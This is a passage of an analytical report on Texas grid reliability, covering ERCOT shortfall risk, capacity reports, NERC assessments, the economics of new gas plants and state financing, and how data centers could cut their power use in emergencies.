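| January 2026 | 7 to 8 a.m. | 1.4% |
| February 2026 | 7 to 8 a.m. | 1.13% |
| March 2026 | 7 to 8 a.m. | 1.64% |
| July 2026 | 8 to 9 p.m. | 0.21% |

The March estimate comes from ERCOT (2026) and the July estimate from Sierra Club, which adds that the chance of rolling outages in July was 0.11%. The table includes lower-level emergencies, in which nobody loses power.

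The estimated chance of a shortfall in January fell by more than four-fifths in a year. ERCOT gained more than 11 GW of capacity between March and November 2025, and NERC credited additional batteries and flexible customers with reducing the risk. This is good evidence that batteries help on an ordinary cold morning, even without sun. The chance of a shortfall in January 2026 was still nearly seven times as high as in July.

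The estimates are less informative about a storm like Uri, because they describe a single day. ERCOT's *MORA February 2026* (2025) includes separate cases for a severe winter storm and for weak wind combined with fewer available batteries.

Demand may already be pushing the risk back up. Whitney Huddleston, a meteorologist at Meteomatics, said ERCOT's December briefing put the risk of an emergency alert higher this winter than last because demand is growing faster (Trapnell, 2026, *How El Niño Could Affect ERCOT This Winter*). NERC's winter assessment of 18 November was more reassuring about Texas. A year earlier, NERC had listed ERCOT among the regions at elevated risk in extreme weather (S&P Global, 2025), but this year the areas of concern were in the Midwest, the Southeast and New England (Walton, 2026, *Fuel constraints could challenge grid this winter, despite resource improvements*).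 Both assessments could be right if the risk in Texas has risen from a low level and is still lower than in those regions.

### How ERCOT discounts each source

ERCOT counts only part of each power source's capacity, depending on how much the source is likely to contribute when the grid is short of power. Adding up the full capacity of every plant would be misleading for planning because solar farms produce nothing after dark. On 22 July, Texas solar farms were running at about 70% of their capacity at 6 p.m. and at zero by 10 p.m.

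For wind, solar and batteries, the usual measure is effective load carrying capability. Astrapé Consulting produced a study of it for ERCOT, *Effective Load Carrying Capability Study*, by Carden, Dombrowsky and Nathan (2025). The calculation starts with a simulation of the grid over many years of weather and random breakdowns, which shows how often supply would fall short. The analyst adds a block of new solar farms, for example, and shortages become rarer. The analyst then adds constant demand until shortages are as frequent as they were at the start. If 1,000 MW of solar farms allows the grid to serve another 100 MW of demand at the same level of risk, their effective capability is 100 MW, or 10%. (These numbers are invented.)

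The percentage for each source depends on what else is on the grid. The first solar farms in Texas helped because the hours of greatest risk were sunny. Those hours now come after sunset, so another solar farm adds little by itself, though it can charge batteries for the evening.

Batteries similarly lose value when shortages last longer. A 100 MW battery that holds 200 MWh can deliver 100 MW throughout a two-hour shortage but only 50 MW throughout a four-hour one. Data centers make this worse by keeping demand high for longer. In its assessment of last winter, NERC wrote that their round-the-clock operation was "lengthening peak demand periods", a passage ERCOT quoted in its preview. Four-hour batteries would recover some of the lost value but cost more.

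### ERCOT's December 2025 capacity report

ERCOT's Capacity, Demand and Reserves report, normally published each May and December, compares this discounted capacity with expected demand over five years. The planning reserve margin is the capacity left over as a percentage of firm demand, meaning demand from customers who have not agreed to cut their use when asked. ERCOT calculates the margin for the hour of highest demand and the hour of highest net load. Its guide to the report explains that the second is the better indicator of risk (ERCOT, 2025).

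The latest report dates from December 2025, because ERCOT skipped the one due in May 2026. According to the Sierra Club, its base case shows a margin of 18.3% at 5 p.m. on the peak day of summer 2026, which then falls every year and turns negative in 2028. A negative margin means that Texas would not have enough power to meet peak demand, even in normal weather with plants performing as expected.

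Almost all of the decline depends on large new customers. Warnken and Olson give the demand figures behind the report, and the last column excludes the projects without signed agreements.

| Summer | Peak demand (GW) | New large loads with signed agreements (GW) | New large loads with officer letters only (GW) | Peak without officer letters (GW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 94.2 | 4.9 | 2.7 | 91.4 |
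| 2027 | 103.7 | 8.7 | 7.4 | 96.3 |
| 2028 | 120.9 | 15.3 | 16.8 | 104.1 |
| 2029 | 127.9 | 17.1 | 21.2 | 106.7 |
| 2030 | 138.0 | 19.6 | 28.2 | 109.8 |

Large loads account for about 40 GW of the 44 GW of growth between 2026 and 2030. The margin turns negative when it does because the forecast has 16 GW of them arriving between the summers of 2027 and 2028. ERCOT had already reduced the utilities' figures, but the first year still looks too high. The report assumed 7.6 GW of new large loads by summer 2026. In July, all the large sites ERCOT had approved to draw power used at most 4.4 GW combined, though the two figures may not cover exactly the same sites.

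An 18.3% margin on demand of 94.2 GW implies about 111 GW of dependable capacity in the late afternoon. That fits July's peak of 91.3 GW, when ERCOT had just over 20 GW to spare. Without the officer-letter projects, the same 111 GW would leave a margin of about 7% in 2028 and 1 or 2% in 2030 if no power plants were built or closed. So the predicted afternoon shortage depends on projects that had not signed agreements. Texas would still need new capacity to keep a comfortable margin, and it would need more at 9 p.m. than this calculation shows.

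The report also uses a stricter test for supply than for demand. A planned power plant counts only if its developer has signed a connection agreement, put up money for the connection and told the utility to start building. Gas plants also need air permits. A data center needed only an officer letter. Developers can build solar farms and batteries fairly quickly, so many of those that will open in 2029 had probably not met the requirements by December 2025. The difference between the tests makes the margins look worse than they are likely to be, especially in the later years.

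ERCOT's recent record also suggests caution. In the most pessimistic scenario of its February 2025 capacity report, demand exceeded supply from summer 2026, according to CBS News Texas' *Texas' power grid could fall short of demand by 2026, ERCOT says* (2025). Supply stayed just ahead in other scenarios, and ERCOT's news release (2025) called the report a "snapshot" of potential supply and demand. Some experts said at the time that ERCOT's assumptions were too gloomy, and they were right about 2026. One summer without a shortage does not disprove a warning about 2028, but the earlier warning is a reason to look at the assumptions before the headline number.

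### The Texas reliability standard

A reserve margin describes one hour and doesn't show how often outages would occur. The PUC has adopted a reliability standard that limits how often supply may fall short, how much demand may go unserved, and how long an outage may last. ERCOT has to simulate every hour of a year under many combinations of weather and breakdowns, and the grid must meet all three limits.

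The limits on the size and length of shortages are particularly relevant to batteries. Two grids could each have one shortage every ten years, but on one it might last an hour on an August evening, and on the other three days in January. More two-hour batteries could prevent the hour-long shortage but would do little about the three-day one, which would be far more dangerous.

Starting in 2026, ERCOT must carry out the assessment at least once every three years, covering the current year and the year three years later. If the grid fails the assessment, ERCOT must give the PUC a list of possible market changes and recommend one, and the independent market monitor reviews the proposals. An inflated demand forecast for 2029 could therefore lead to a more expensive market design.

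The first assessment is late because it needs the new load forecast, which the governor's audit has delayed. ERCOT has run trial simulations for 2026, which produced the provisional target margins of 22% for summer and 20% for winter that Hanson and colleagues reported. It also prepared more cautious assumptions about how well power plants will run in cold weather. For the assessment itself, ERCOT proposed testing a low and a high amount of studied load on top of the most mature projects in Batch Zero. That would be more useful than a single forecast because it would show roughly how many data centers the grid could serve before failing the standard.

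### NERC's long-term assessment

NERC's latest long-term assessment, from 29 January 2026, rates ERCOT and five other areas as high risk. NERC's Mark Olson told Power Magazine that a high-risk area falls short of its target reserve margin or exceeds NERC's limits on unmet demand at some point in the next five years. Those limits correspond roughly to losing power on one day in ten years, so a high-risk area can still go many years without a shortfall.

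NERC agrees with ERCOT about when shortages are most likely. Texas RE's *2025 Long-Term Reliability Assessment* places the risk mainly on summer evenings, peaking at 9 p.m., and on winter mornings and evenings. NERC found no shortage at the traditional summer afternoon peak. It also credited additional batteries and better management of their charge with improving the outlook since its previous assessment.

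Warnken and Olson's slides compare NERC's simulations of 2027 and 2029. The near-term results are better than those from a year earlier. By 2029, the risky periods in summer and winter get longer, and new ones appear in spring and autumn, when owners take plants out of service for maintenance. Those seasons have usually been safe because people use less heating and air conditioning. A data center uses about as much power in April as in August, so each new one reduces how much capacity owners can shut down for repairs. A small example came on 23 March 2026, when many plants were down for maintenance and evening demand was high. Grid Status reported that the price of one kind of reserve reached $683 per megawatt-hour, about twice its highest price on the evening of the July record.

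NERC's high-risk rating adds only limited independent support to ERCOT's warning because NERC relies on demand forecasts from grid operators, including ERCOT. The forecast ERCOT sent dates from the first half of 2025, the same period as the adjusted forecast behind its own capacity report. If ERCOT counted too many data centers, both NERC's assessment and ERCOT's report overstate the shortage. In February, NERC's staff noted that newer ERCOT forecasts showed demand growing more slowly over the next few years, because of delayed and canceled data centers, and continuing to rise after that.

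The next assessment may have the same weakness. The Batch Zero forecast that ERCOT meant to send NERC by late September is delayed, so unless NERC waits or ERCOT sends a better forecast, the assessment will again include large loads from the 2025 forecast. Its findings about which hours are risky should still be reliable, because those depend mainly on sunset, cold mornings and how long batteries can supply power, but the size of the predicted shortage will depend mostly on how many data centers ERCOT's forecast includes.

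## Whether enough gas and other dispatchable plants will be built

By June 2026, developers had applied to connect about 78 GW of new gas plants to the Texas grid, more than the 65 GW of large projects that Vegas described. They will probably build only 10 to 15 GW of that capacity by 2032. Low power prices make new plants hard to finance, and a company that decides to build one today may not be able to switch it on until 2030.

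### What companies have applied to build

Vegas told the senators that about 460 GW of generation was waiting to connect, The Texas Tribune reported. ERCOT (2026), in its operational overview for June, gave the breakdown on 30 June:

| Source | Capacity in the queue (GW) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Batteries | 170.9 | 37% |
| Solar | 161.6 | 35% |
| Gas | 77.6 | 17% |
| Wind | 48.0 | 10% |
| Everything else | 4.7 | 1% |

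Renewables and batteries make up 82% of this queue, while Vegas's "well over 90 percent" referred to the capacity now joining the grid. Timing probably explains much of the difference. A battery takes less than two years to build and a gas plant about four, so many of the gas plants in the queue could not be running yet. Both percentages count a megawatt of solar the same as a megawatt of gas.

Most projects in a queue like this are never built. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that about 14% of the capacity that applied to connect to US grids between 2000 and 2018 was running by the end of 2023. At that rate, Texas would get about 11 GW of gas plants and 47 GW of solar farms and batteries from its current queue. The Texas rate may be higher because ERCOT connects plants faster than most grids do, but the turbine shortage, which the national figure mostly predates, could lower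 it for gas plants.

Federal tax incentives for wind and solar expire at the end of 2027, according to ERCOT's *2026 LTSA Update Current Trends Capacity Expansion Results* (2025). If developers then build fewer solar farms, gas will make up a larger share of new capacity even without any extra gas plants. The number of gigawatts that can run all night is therefore a better measure of progress than Vegas's percentage.

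### Why an energy-only market may not pay for a gas plant

*ERCOT CONE Workshop* (Newell, Thompson and colleagues, 2025), a presentation that two consulting firms prepared for ERCOT, puts the cost of a peaker, a gas plant designed to run only in the busiest hours, at more than $1,500 per kilowatt if it opens in 2029 or later. Investors who want a return of 9.5% a year over 20 years need about $170 per kilowatt each year. Staff, maintenance, insurance and property tax add about $24, so the plant has to earn about $194 per kilowatt each year after paying for its fuel.

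At a gas price of $3.60 per million British thermal units (MMBtu), fuel and other running costs are about $35 per megawatt-hour. The table shows how many hours a year the plant would have to run to cover its fixed costs at different power prices. The last column uses the lower figure of $140 per kilowatt that the PUC adopted for planning in 2024.

| Power price per megawatt-hour | Hours needed at $194 per kW | Hours needed at $140 per kW |
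|---|---|---|
| $5,000 (the cap) | 39 | 28 |
| $1,000 | 201 | 145 |
| $378 (highest price on 22 July 2026) | 566 | 408 |
| $125 | 2,156 | 1,556 |

The plant would also earn a little in ordinary hours, so the actual numbers are somewhat lower. But it must average this income over 20 years, and no lender knows how many expensive hours there will be in 2038.

Texas also limits how much a plant can earn in a year of severe shortages. The $5,000 cap applies to generators' offers, and a program the PUC approved after Winter Storm Uri holds prices down in long emergencies, according to the American Public Power Association's *Texas Regulators Vote to Immediately Implement New ERCOT Emergency Pricing Program*. ERCOT also lowers the cap for the rest of the year once a typical peaker would have earned three times its annual cost. The PUC still uses a 2012 estimate of that cost, $105 per kilowatt, so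 the lower cap takes effect at $315 per kilowatt. That amount would cover the example plant's costs for about 19 months, so an owner can't rely on one year of very high prices to pay for the plant through five quiet years.

### How solar and batteries removed the expensive hours

ERCOT used to add a shortage payment to the power price whenever reserves ran low. McDonald (2026), in *Overview of 2025 State of the Market Report for ERCOT*, found that the payment applied in 1,458 hours of 2022, averaging $36.90 per megawatt-hour, and in 57 hours of 2025, averaging $2.26. A plant that ran in all those hours would have collected about $54 per kilowatt of capacity from the payment in 2022 and 13 cents in 2025. ERCOT has since built the value of scarce reserves into the power price itself, but the effect on prices was still minimal.

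McDonald, who directs ERCOT's independent market monitor, credits most of the change to solar and batteries. Reserves ready to respond averaged about 5 GW between 2016 and 2022 and more than 11 GW in 2025. Solar farms push down afternoon prices, and battery owners buy some of that cheap power and sell it in the evening. Each new battery competes for the same few expensive hours, which reduces income for both batteries and gas plants.

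Prices in ordinary hours don't make up for the loss. Monthly average real-time prices ranged from about $30 to $43 per megawatt-hour in 2025 and from about $22 to $39 between February and May 2026, according to Potomac Economics' *ERCOT Wholesale Electricity Market Monthly Report* (2026). Natural gas cost 61% more in 2025 than in 2024, while the full wholesale cost of electricity rose only 13.8%.

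Winter Storm Fern was expensive for customers but still gave investors little reason to build gas plants. *Disappearing Wind and Solar Cost Texans $766 Million Extra in 17 Hours*, by Energy Bad Boys, blames falling wind and solar output for prices that peaked at $1,832 per megawatt-hour in the day-ahead market and $871 in real time. Even if a gas plant had sold power at the $1,832 peak for all 17 hours, it would have earned $31 per kilowatt before fuel costs, less than a sixth of what the example plant needs in a year.

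### How data centers could bring them back

Data centers add to net load in every hour, so existing gas plants would at first run longer and prices in ordinary hours would rise a little. Once those plants are all running and the batteries are nearly empty, meeting another gigawatt of demand is much more expensive. A few gigawatts of new demand could therefore turn a year with almost no hours of scarce power into one with dozens.

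Constant demand could also support combined-cycle plants, which use their waste heat to make more electricity. They cost $2,000 per kilowatt or more but burn about a third less gas than a peaker for the same power. At $2,000 per kilowatt and a 9.5% return, a plant running 8,000 hours a year would need an average price of about $54 per megawatt-hour, almost 50% more than the 2025 average of about $37. Prices would have to stay that high for most of the year, but they wouldn't have to reach the cap.

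Plants built in response to high prices tend to open together years later and push prices down again. Ascend Analytics argued in Energy-Storage.news' *ERCOT BESS revenue ‘roller coaster’ is a feature, not a bug* that without a capacity market, Texas needs scarcity to attract new plants, but that scarcity is naturally unstable. Investors who expect prices to fall want their money back quickly. For PJM, a large grid in the eastern United States, Newell and colleagues estimated that a peaker would need 56% more income per year if investors expected high prices to last only three years. They saw a "material risk" that even high prices would not attract enough new plants under present conditions.

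Long contracts with customers, like the one behind NRG's 1.2 GW plant, avoid much of this problem.

### The Texas Energy Fund

After Uri, the state decided to help finance power plants rather than rely on prices alone. The Legislature created the Texas Energy Fund in 2023, voters approved it, and lawmakers have appropriated $9 billion for its four programs, according to Strategic Partnerships' *Texas backs new 860 megawatt natural gas project in Ward County*. The largest program lends money for new plants in ERCOT, up to a total of 10,000 MW. Another pays a bonus to plants of at least 100 MW that connect before June 2029 and perform well afterward.

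A typical loan covers 60% of a plant's cost at 3% interest for 20 years. Those were the terms for a 570 MW plant in June (Office of the Texas Governor, *Governor Abbott Announces Texas Energy Fund Loan For 570 MW North Texas*). The same terms would reduce what the example peaker has to earn from $194 to about $152 per kilowatt a year, which would take 31 hours at the price cap instead of 39. This helps, but a plant still can't cover its costs if prices are almost never high. The $152 estimate is also generous because it assumes a 9.5% return on the owners' share of the money, and owners usually want more.

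Developers submitted more than 70 applications to the Texas Energy Fund for over 38 GW, and in August 2024 the PUC chose 17 projects totaling 9.7 GW for closer review, according to Latitude Media's *The Texas Energy Fund’s first projects are coming online*. Companies then began to withdraw, citing equipment shortages, slow permits and high costs. By August 2025 the PUC had approved only two loans, totaling $321 million for 578 MW, according to The Texas Tribune's *Texas’ $7.2 billion loan program for gas power plants has approved two* (2025). Walt Baum, who represents the gas generators, called it "a challenging market" for developers.

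Progress has been faster since. The 460 MW Pin Oak Creek plant, the first with a loan, connected to the grid on 5 May 2026, and NRG's T.H. Wharton expansion in Houston followed. At the July hearing, Gleeson counted eight loans for about 5,000 MW and four more projects, totaling 2,300 MW, under review. A ninth loan on 7 October, for a 452 MW plant in Reeves County due in 2027, brought the total to 5,446 MW (San Angelo LIVE!'s *Gov. Abbott Announces Texas Energy Fund Loan for 452 MW West Texas* (2026)).

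The plants Gleeson listed total 7.3 GW, about 11% of the 65 GW of large projects. If data centers and other large projects add only 20 to 35 GW to peak demand, the plants would equal 21% to 36% of that increase. Several will open late in the period. Vistra's 860 MW plant is due in 2028, according to the Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Announces Texas Energy Fund Loan For 860 MW Of New* (2026). The largest plant, at about 1.3 GW, is due in 2029.

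It is harder to say how many of these plants exist because of the fund. NRG's chief executive said the company had prepared its three sites years before the program began, and Pin Oak Creek was also under development before then. A withdrawal can mean that a plant is lost or that it no longer needs state help. Nightpeak Energy left in February 2026 because the state insisted on being repaid first in a default, and private lenders wanted the same protection. Hull Street Energy no longer needed a state loan for more than 1 GW of new gas capacity because it had found other financing, though it said the fund had been "critical in spurring" the project.

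*Texas fund fuels part-time gas power plants* (Webb, 2026) reports that Republican lawmakers and state regulators worry the fund won't bring enough gas plants. The fund has mostly helped peakers, which run when demand is highest. Peakers suit evenings and cold mornings and can run all night if necessary, but they burn too much fuel to serve a constant load cheaply.

### Paying plants to stand by

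Texas has also created the Dispatchable Reliability Reserve Service (DRRS), which will pay plants to stand ready for evenings when demand is higher than forecast or wind and solar output is lower. ERCOT's board adopted it on 2 June 2026, and the PUC approved it on 9 July. House Bill 1500, the 2023 law behind the service, requires participants to be able to start within two hours and run for at least four hours, which is longer than most Texas batteries can last at full power.

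Five members of ERCOT's technical committee, from independent generators and cooperatives, voted against the design in April. ERCOT reported that several of them wanted DRRS to help the grid meet a broader reliability standard, while ERCOT had designed it for day-to-day surprises. The difference matters to a bank because ERCOT may buy little of a service that covers forecast errors when forecasts improve, but could keep buying one tied to a reliability standard until Texas had enough plants.

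ERCOT reasonably answers that its operators need plants on standby for when a forecast goes wrong, and that without the Dispatchable Reliability Reserve Service (DRRS) they often have to order plants to run outside the market. These orders have totaled thousands of plant-hours every year since 2021, compared with 202 to 613 a year from 2017 through 2020. Paying for standby through a market is more open and lets plants compete on price to provide it.

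McDonald questions whether ERCOT needs more reserves. ERCOT argues that it does because renewable output varies and batteries run out. McDonald replies that if these risks were serious today, they would cause shortages, which have become very rare. He also warns that excess reserves hold down energy prices, making new plants less profitable. Lower energy prices could therefore offset part of what a gas plant gains from DRRS payments.

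DRRS would have to be very large to finance many plants. ERCOT spent $17.64 million on all day-ahead reserves in May 2026. At that rate, it would spend about $212 million a year, enough to cover the fixed costs of just over 1 GW of new peakers. McDonald's argument is convincing for 2026, but how much reserve Texas will need in 2030 is still uncertain, because data centers may have used up the surplus by then.

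A second program from House Bill 1500, the generation firming rule, places requirements on new power plants instead of on customers. Owners of plants that sign connection agreements in 2027 or later must show that they can supply power in the riskiest hours. A solar farm could comply by contracting with a battery or a gas plant. In its April overview, ERCOT (2026) said the rule had to reach its board by September to meet the legal deadline of 1 December 2027.

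Supporters of firming have a fair point that solar farms rely on other owners' plants after sunset and should help pay for them. But requiring each owner to arrange its own backup may be wasteful, because the grid only needs enough power in total. The rule also may not lead to many gas plants, because a solar developer can comply faster with a battery if the riskiest period lasts only a few hours.

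### Turbines, costs and gas supply

Gas plants take years to build even when funding is available. Newell and colleagues estimate that a peaker takes 44 months from the final decision to build until it begins operating, up from 20 months in their 2022 study, and that a combined-cycle plant takes 50 months. Most of the increase comes from waiting for turbines and transformers. In late 2025, the delivery backlog for large turbines already extended into 2029 and beyond, and the shortage had led some Texas Energy Fund applicants to withdraw.

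On those timelines, a company that commits in December 2026 could open a peaker in August 2030 or a combined-cycle plant in February 2031. For a plant to help in the summer of 2032, its owner has to commit by about the middle or end of 2028. Because of the turbine shortage, new projects can do almost nothing to help within the "two to three years" Vegas mentioned, but companies still have some time to prepare for 2032.

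Waiting has also become expensive. These figures come from American Public Power Association, KSST Radio's *Abbott Announces $278 Million Loan for Freestone County Power Plant Ahead of* (2025), the governor's office, and Newell and colleagues:

| Plant or type of plant | Cost per kilowatt |
|---|---|
| T.H. Wharton expansion, opened in 2026 | Under $790 |
| Pin Oak Creek, opened in 2026 | About $1,010 |
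| 570 MW plant in North Texas, loan signed in June 2026 | About $1,200 |
| Peakers opening in 2029 or later | Over $1,500 |
| Combined-cycle plants opening in 2029 or later | $2,000 or more |
| Small turbines and engines with shorter waits | Near or above $3,000 |

The first two plants used sites and equipment that their owners had secured early, so the plants' costs are a poor guide to what a newcomer would pay.

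Turbine manufacturers are expanding cautiously. The Power Bill, an industry newsletter, reported in June 2026 that GE Vernova was aiming to produce 20 GW of turbines a year by mid-2026 and could reach about 24 GW by mid-2028. Buyers around the world compete for those turbines. Newell and colleagues' rough estimate for the whole United States was 50 GW of new gas plants by 2030, only part of which will be in Texas.

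Fuel is a much smaller obstacle. The same newsletter cites a federal forecast that gas will average about $3.60 per MMBtu in 2026, and each extra dollar per MMBtu would add only about $9 to the cost of a megawatt-hour from a peaker. Several of the plants with state loans are in the West Texas oil fields, close to the gas. Uri showed that getting gas to plants in a hard freeze is a separate problem from its price.

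According to Wilden, Ascend expects more than 80% of new large loads seeking connection to lack matching generation by 2030. The shortfall is less serious than that figure suggests, because most of the unmatched projects would never have opened. If Ascend is counting the whole queue of about 474 GW, the remaining fifth is still about 95 GW, more than the July record.

Known projects give a better idea of what might be built. The state loans signed or under review cover about 6.4 GW of plants that had not opened by summer 2026. Hull Street's project and NRG's contracted plant add more than 2 GW. Some of these will fail, and other developers will decide to build by 2028. Given these projects and the 11 GW implied by the national completion rate, 10 to 15 GW of new gas by 2032 is plausible, though the range is a rough judgment.

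That much gas capacity could produce 100 to 150 GWh over ten hours of darkness. If data centers and other large projects add 20 GW of demand, it would more than cover the shortfall on a summer night with little wind. If they add 35 GW, it would cover about half the shortfall, and new batteries and wind farms would have to supply the remaining 80 to 130 GWh. The batteries with signed agreements hold only about 51 GWh.

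### Nuclear, geothermal and longer-lasting batteries

Nuclear and geothermal plants could run all night without burning gas, but they are unlikely to contribute much by 2032. In June, ERCOT's queue held just 4.7 GW of projects other than solar, batteries, wind and gas, and most of those probably won't be built either. The last two large reactors finished in the United States, at Vogtle in Georgia, took about ten years to build. ERCOT's long-term planning model, which extends to 2041, includes small modular reactors as an option. A first small reactor or a few geothermal wells by 2032 would be useful evidence of what could be built in the following decade, but would hardly affect the shortage Vegas described.

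Longer-duration batteries could help much sooner. They take about 20 months to develop, less than half as long as a peaker, though large ones also need scarce transformers. ERCOT's planning model now includes four-hour and six-hour batteries alongside the usual two-hour ones.

Whether batteries can replace gas plants depends on how long the shortage lasts. Newell and colleagues estimate that in PJM, a four-hour battery costs only about 8% more per year than a gas peaker with the same output. For a four-hour evening peak, those costs are close enough that the battery's faster construction makes it the better choice. Over ten dark hours, however, a 1 GW peaker can deliver 10 GWh and a 1 GW four-hour battery only 4 GWh, so matching the peaker would take two and a half times as many batteries and cost about 2.7 times as much as the peaker. Six-hour batteries would narrow the gap but not close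 it.

### The case against subsidizing gas

Goggin (2026) and Vegas draw opposite conclusions from the same figure. In March testimony on federal policy, Goggin argued that if wind, solar and batteries make up over 90% of what developers want to build, the government should remove obstacles to them and stop forcing uneconomic plants to stay open. On this view, low prices serve to discourage plants that customers don't need. The 2025 surplus that McDonald found supports that view for now.

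Subsidies also work badly when factories can't make turbines any faster. If every developer in Texas received more money, they would spend some of it outbidding one another for the same turbines. State loans are less prone to this problem than a general payment, because they go to particular projects and borrowers have to repay them. But they still use public money for some plants that private lenders would have financed.

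A payment to every plant would be far more expensive. If Texas paid $100 per kilowatt a year to all of its roughly 90 GW of gas, coal and nuclear plants, the bill would be $9 billion, or about $18 for every megawatt-hour the state used in 2025. That is half the average wholesale price. Lower energy prices might return part of the money, but most of it would go to plants that already exist. Paying the same rate only to 10 GW of new plants would cost $1 billion. (The $100 is an invented figure, chosen because it would close about half of the example peaker's gap.)

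In states such as North Carolina, customers carry the risk that a new plant won't be needed. Regulators there refused Duke Energy's request for a gas turbine in September 2026 because of its "staggering" cost and uncertain need, according to Utility Dive's *Duke denied ‘staggering’ gas ask* (2026). Duke had not shown how much the plant would serve data centers. In Texas, investors normally bear the loss if they build a plant for customers who never arrive, and a broad subsidy would move some of that risk to the public.

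Goggin's argument is weaker for 2030. Today's prices reflect little of the demand from data centers that haven't opened, and developers have to order turbines years ahead. This justifies some help for plants that can run through a long, windless night, especially if their developers already have turbines on order. It is a weak reason to pay every gas plant in the state, and it doesn't rule out having the data centers that need the power sign the contracts themselves.

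## Whether data centers will cut their use, and what happens if they disconnect suddenly

If large projects add 35 GW to peak demand by 2032, the gas plants likely to open by then would cover only about half of the shortfall on a windless summer night. Data centers could close much of the remaining gap by drawing less from the grid when power is short. Many could do this for a few hours, and Texas law allows ERCOT to force cuts in an emergency, but there is little evidence that AI data centers will cut their use by choice. Their ability to disconnect quickly is also a danger, because one brief fault can make many sites disconnect at once.

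### Ways to draw less from the grid

A data center can relieve the grid by computing less or by getting its power from somewhere else.

| Method | Effect on the grid | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Pause or slow the computing | Demand falls | Work stops or takes longer |
| Move the work to another region | Demand falls in Texas | Needs idle computers elsewhere |
| Run backup generators | The site replaces grid power and keeps computing | Stored fuel and air permits limit the hours |
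| Discharge batteries | The site replaces grid power almost instantly | They run out, then need to recharge |
| Run its own power plant all year | The site needs less grid power in every hour | The site may need the grid when the plant fails |

A company can also register a site with ERCOT as a "controllable load resource". The company tells ERCOT the price above which it would rather not use power, and ERCOT's software then lowers the site's demand the same way it raises a gas plant's output. *Rethinking Load Growth* (Norris, Profeta and colleagues, 2025) reports that ERCOT has called this the best arrangement for reliability. ERCOT's operators can count on a cut they have scheduled, without having to guess what a company will do on its own.

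### Crypto mines, AI training and services for users

Crypto miners are the easiest to switch off, and ERCOT assumed in its 2025 forecast that most of their demand would disappear when net load peaked. AI training can also pause for a while, because the software saves its progress at intervals and the company loses little besides time. Services that answer users are harder to interrupt, though a company with spare computers in another state can send some requests there. The same building can run both training and user services, and the mix can change from month to month, so it is hard to tell from a developer's application how flexible the site will be.

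Idle computers are expensive, however. Suppose an AI data center costs $40 million per megawatt, including its computers, and lasts five years (both figures are assumptions). The owner then has to earn about $900 per megawatt-hour of computing just to pay for the equipment. The owner would have no reason to stop at $378, the highest power price on the day of the July 2026 record, but might well stop at the $5,000 cap. This is why miners, responding to price alone, cut their use at much lower prices than AI companies do.

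### What Senate Bill 6 requires

Senate Bill 6, the 2025 law on large customers, has four provisions on cutting power use. The table is based on the final text of the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 6*.

| Provision | Sites covered | When it applies | What it still depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cuts during rolling outages | Sites connected at transmission voltage after 31 December 2025 | When ERCOT orders utilities to cut customers off | Each utility's plan and switching equipment |
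| Orders to use backup generators or cut demand | New or expanded sites of 75 MW or more whose backup can supply at least half their demand | Around an energy emergency, once ERCOT has used nearly all the reserves it can buy | Connection standards from the PUC and a trigger set by ERCOT |
| Payment for cuts | Sites of 75 MW or more | Before an expected emergency, with at least 24 hours' notice | A service that ERCOT has to design |
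| Conditions on sites beside existing power plants | New large sites sharing a connection with a plant that previously served only the grid | Whenever the PUC's conditions for that site apply | A separate PUC decision for each site |

The provision on rolling outages is the broadest. It exempts critical gas facilities and industrial sites where losing power would be dangerous, but it should apply to most of the 65 GW of projects behind the 175 GW figure, because few of them were connected by the end of 2025. Utilities must install any equipment needed for the cuts before a site connects, and must coordinate with the customer where they can. But the law does not require utilities to cut off data centers before neighborhoods, or specify how much of a site's demand must be cut.

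ERCOT can use the backup generator provision earlier, which could help it avoid rolling outages. A site can either start its generators or cut its demand. The law does not exempt anyone from pollution limits, so a site that has used up the generator hours in its air permit would have to cut its demand. In March 2026 the connection standards that would put this provision into effect were still a draft, with comments due on 17 April, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Texas Senate Bill 6 Update* (2026).

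The payment provision excludes any customer that already cuts its use when prices rise or sells ERCOT another reliability service. This keeps ERCOT from paying a miner for a cut it would have made anyway, but it also leaves ERCOT seeking cuts from the customers least inclined to make them. A day's notice should suit AI training, but a site that accepts the payment has to stay down until the emergency ends or ERCOT can safely bring it back.

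### Data centers beside existing power plants

When a data center wants to set up beside an existing power plant, Senate Bill 6 gives ERCOT 120 days to study the arrangement and the PUC another 60 days to approve it, reject it or attach conditions. If the PUC misses its deadline, the arrangement goes ahead. A plant that used to offer the grid 500 MW of dispatchable power must still be able to offer 500 MW when ERCOT expects an emergency, even if the data center has to shut down.

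In April 2026, the PUC voted 5–0 to let a proposed data center draw on an existing wind farm. Regulators indicated that the data center's service could be interrupted in an emergency with an hour's notice or less, according to E&E News' *Texas regulators let data center tap existing wind farm*.

In July, the PUC went further in an order on a 260 MW AI data center, the second planned beside a 265.5 MW wind farm. The developer argued that the second data center should face looser rules because the two together would use about 525 MW, more than the wind farm could produce. The PUC disagreed, Construction Dive reported. In a grid emergency, the site must be able to cut its full load within 30 minutes, by physically opening a breaker if necessary, and it cannot join paid programs for cutting demand. White & Case's *PUCT affirms curtailment authority over co-located data centers* (2026) concludes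 more generally that emergency cuts can exceed the capacity of the neighboring generator.

The PUC's reasoning applies especially well to a wind farm, because on a windless night both data centers could be drawing all their power from the grid. A cut limited to the wind farm's capacity would then leave about half of that demand on the grid.

### The control-room tool

ERCOT has built software called the Large Load Curtailment Manager to carry out these orders. Its first version, due to go live in late June 2026, covers only the sites beside existing generators. Operators can use it to see what those sites are doing and send them an electronic instruction to cut their use. ERCOT's pricing software then corrects for the ordered cut, so that the drop in demand doesn't make power look plentiful.

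In its June overview, ERCOT said that registration, performance requirements and the tool's full scope depended on a rule change it had yet to propose. It planned to spend the rest of 2026 adding live data from large sites and preparing companies to receive instructions. ERCOT had the legal basis to order emergency cuts that summer, but most of the system for doing so from one screen was unfinished.

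### How much room brief cuts could make

The best-known estimate of how much flexible demand the grid could add comes from Duke University. Norris and colleagues took 22 grid areas that serve 95% of the country's peak demand and asked how much constant new demand each could add without exceeding the peak its planners already prepare for. Demand is well below that peak for most of the year, so a new customer that cuts back during the few hours of highest demand can use capacity that would otherwise sit idle.

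| Share of its yearly energy the new load gives up | Equivalent hours at full power | New load ERCOT could add (GW) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 22 | 6.5 |
| 0.5% | 44 | 10.0 |
| 1% | 88 | 14.7 |

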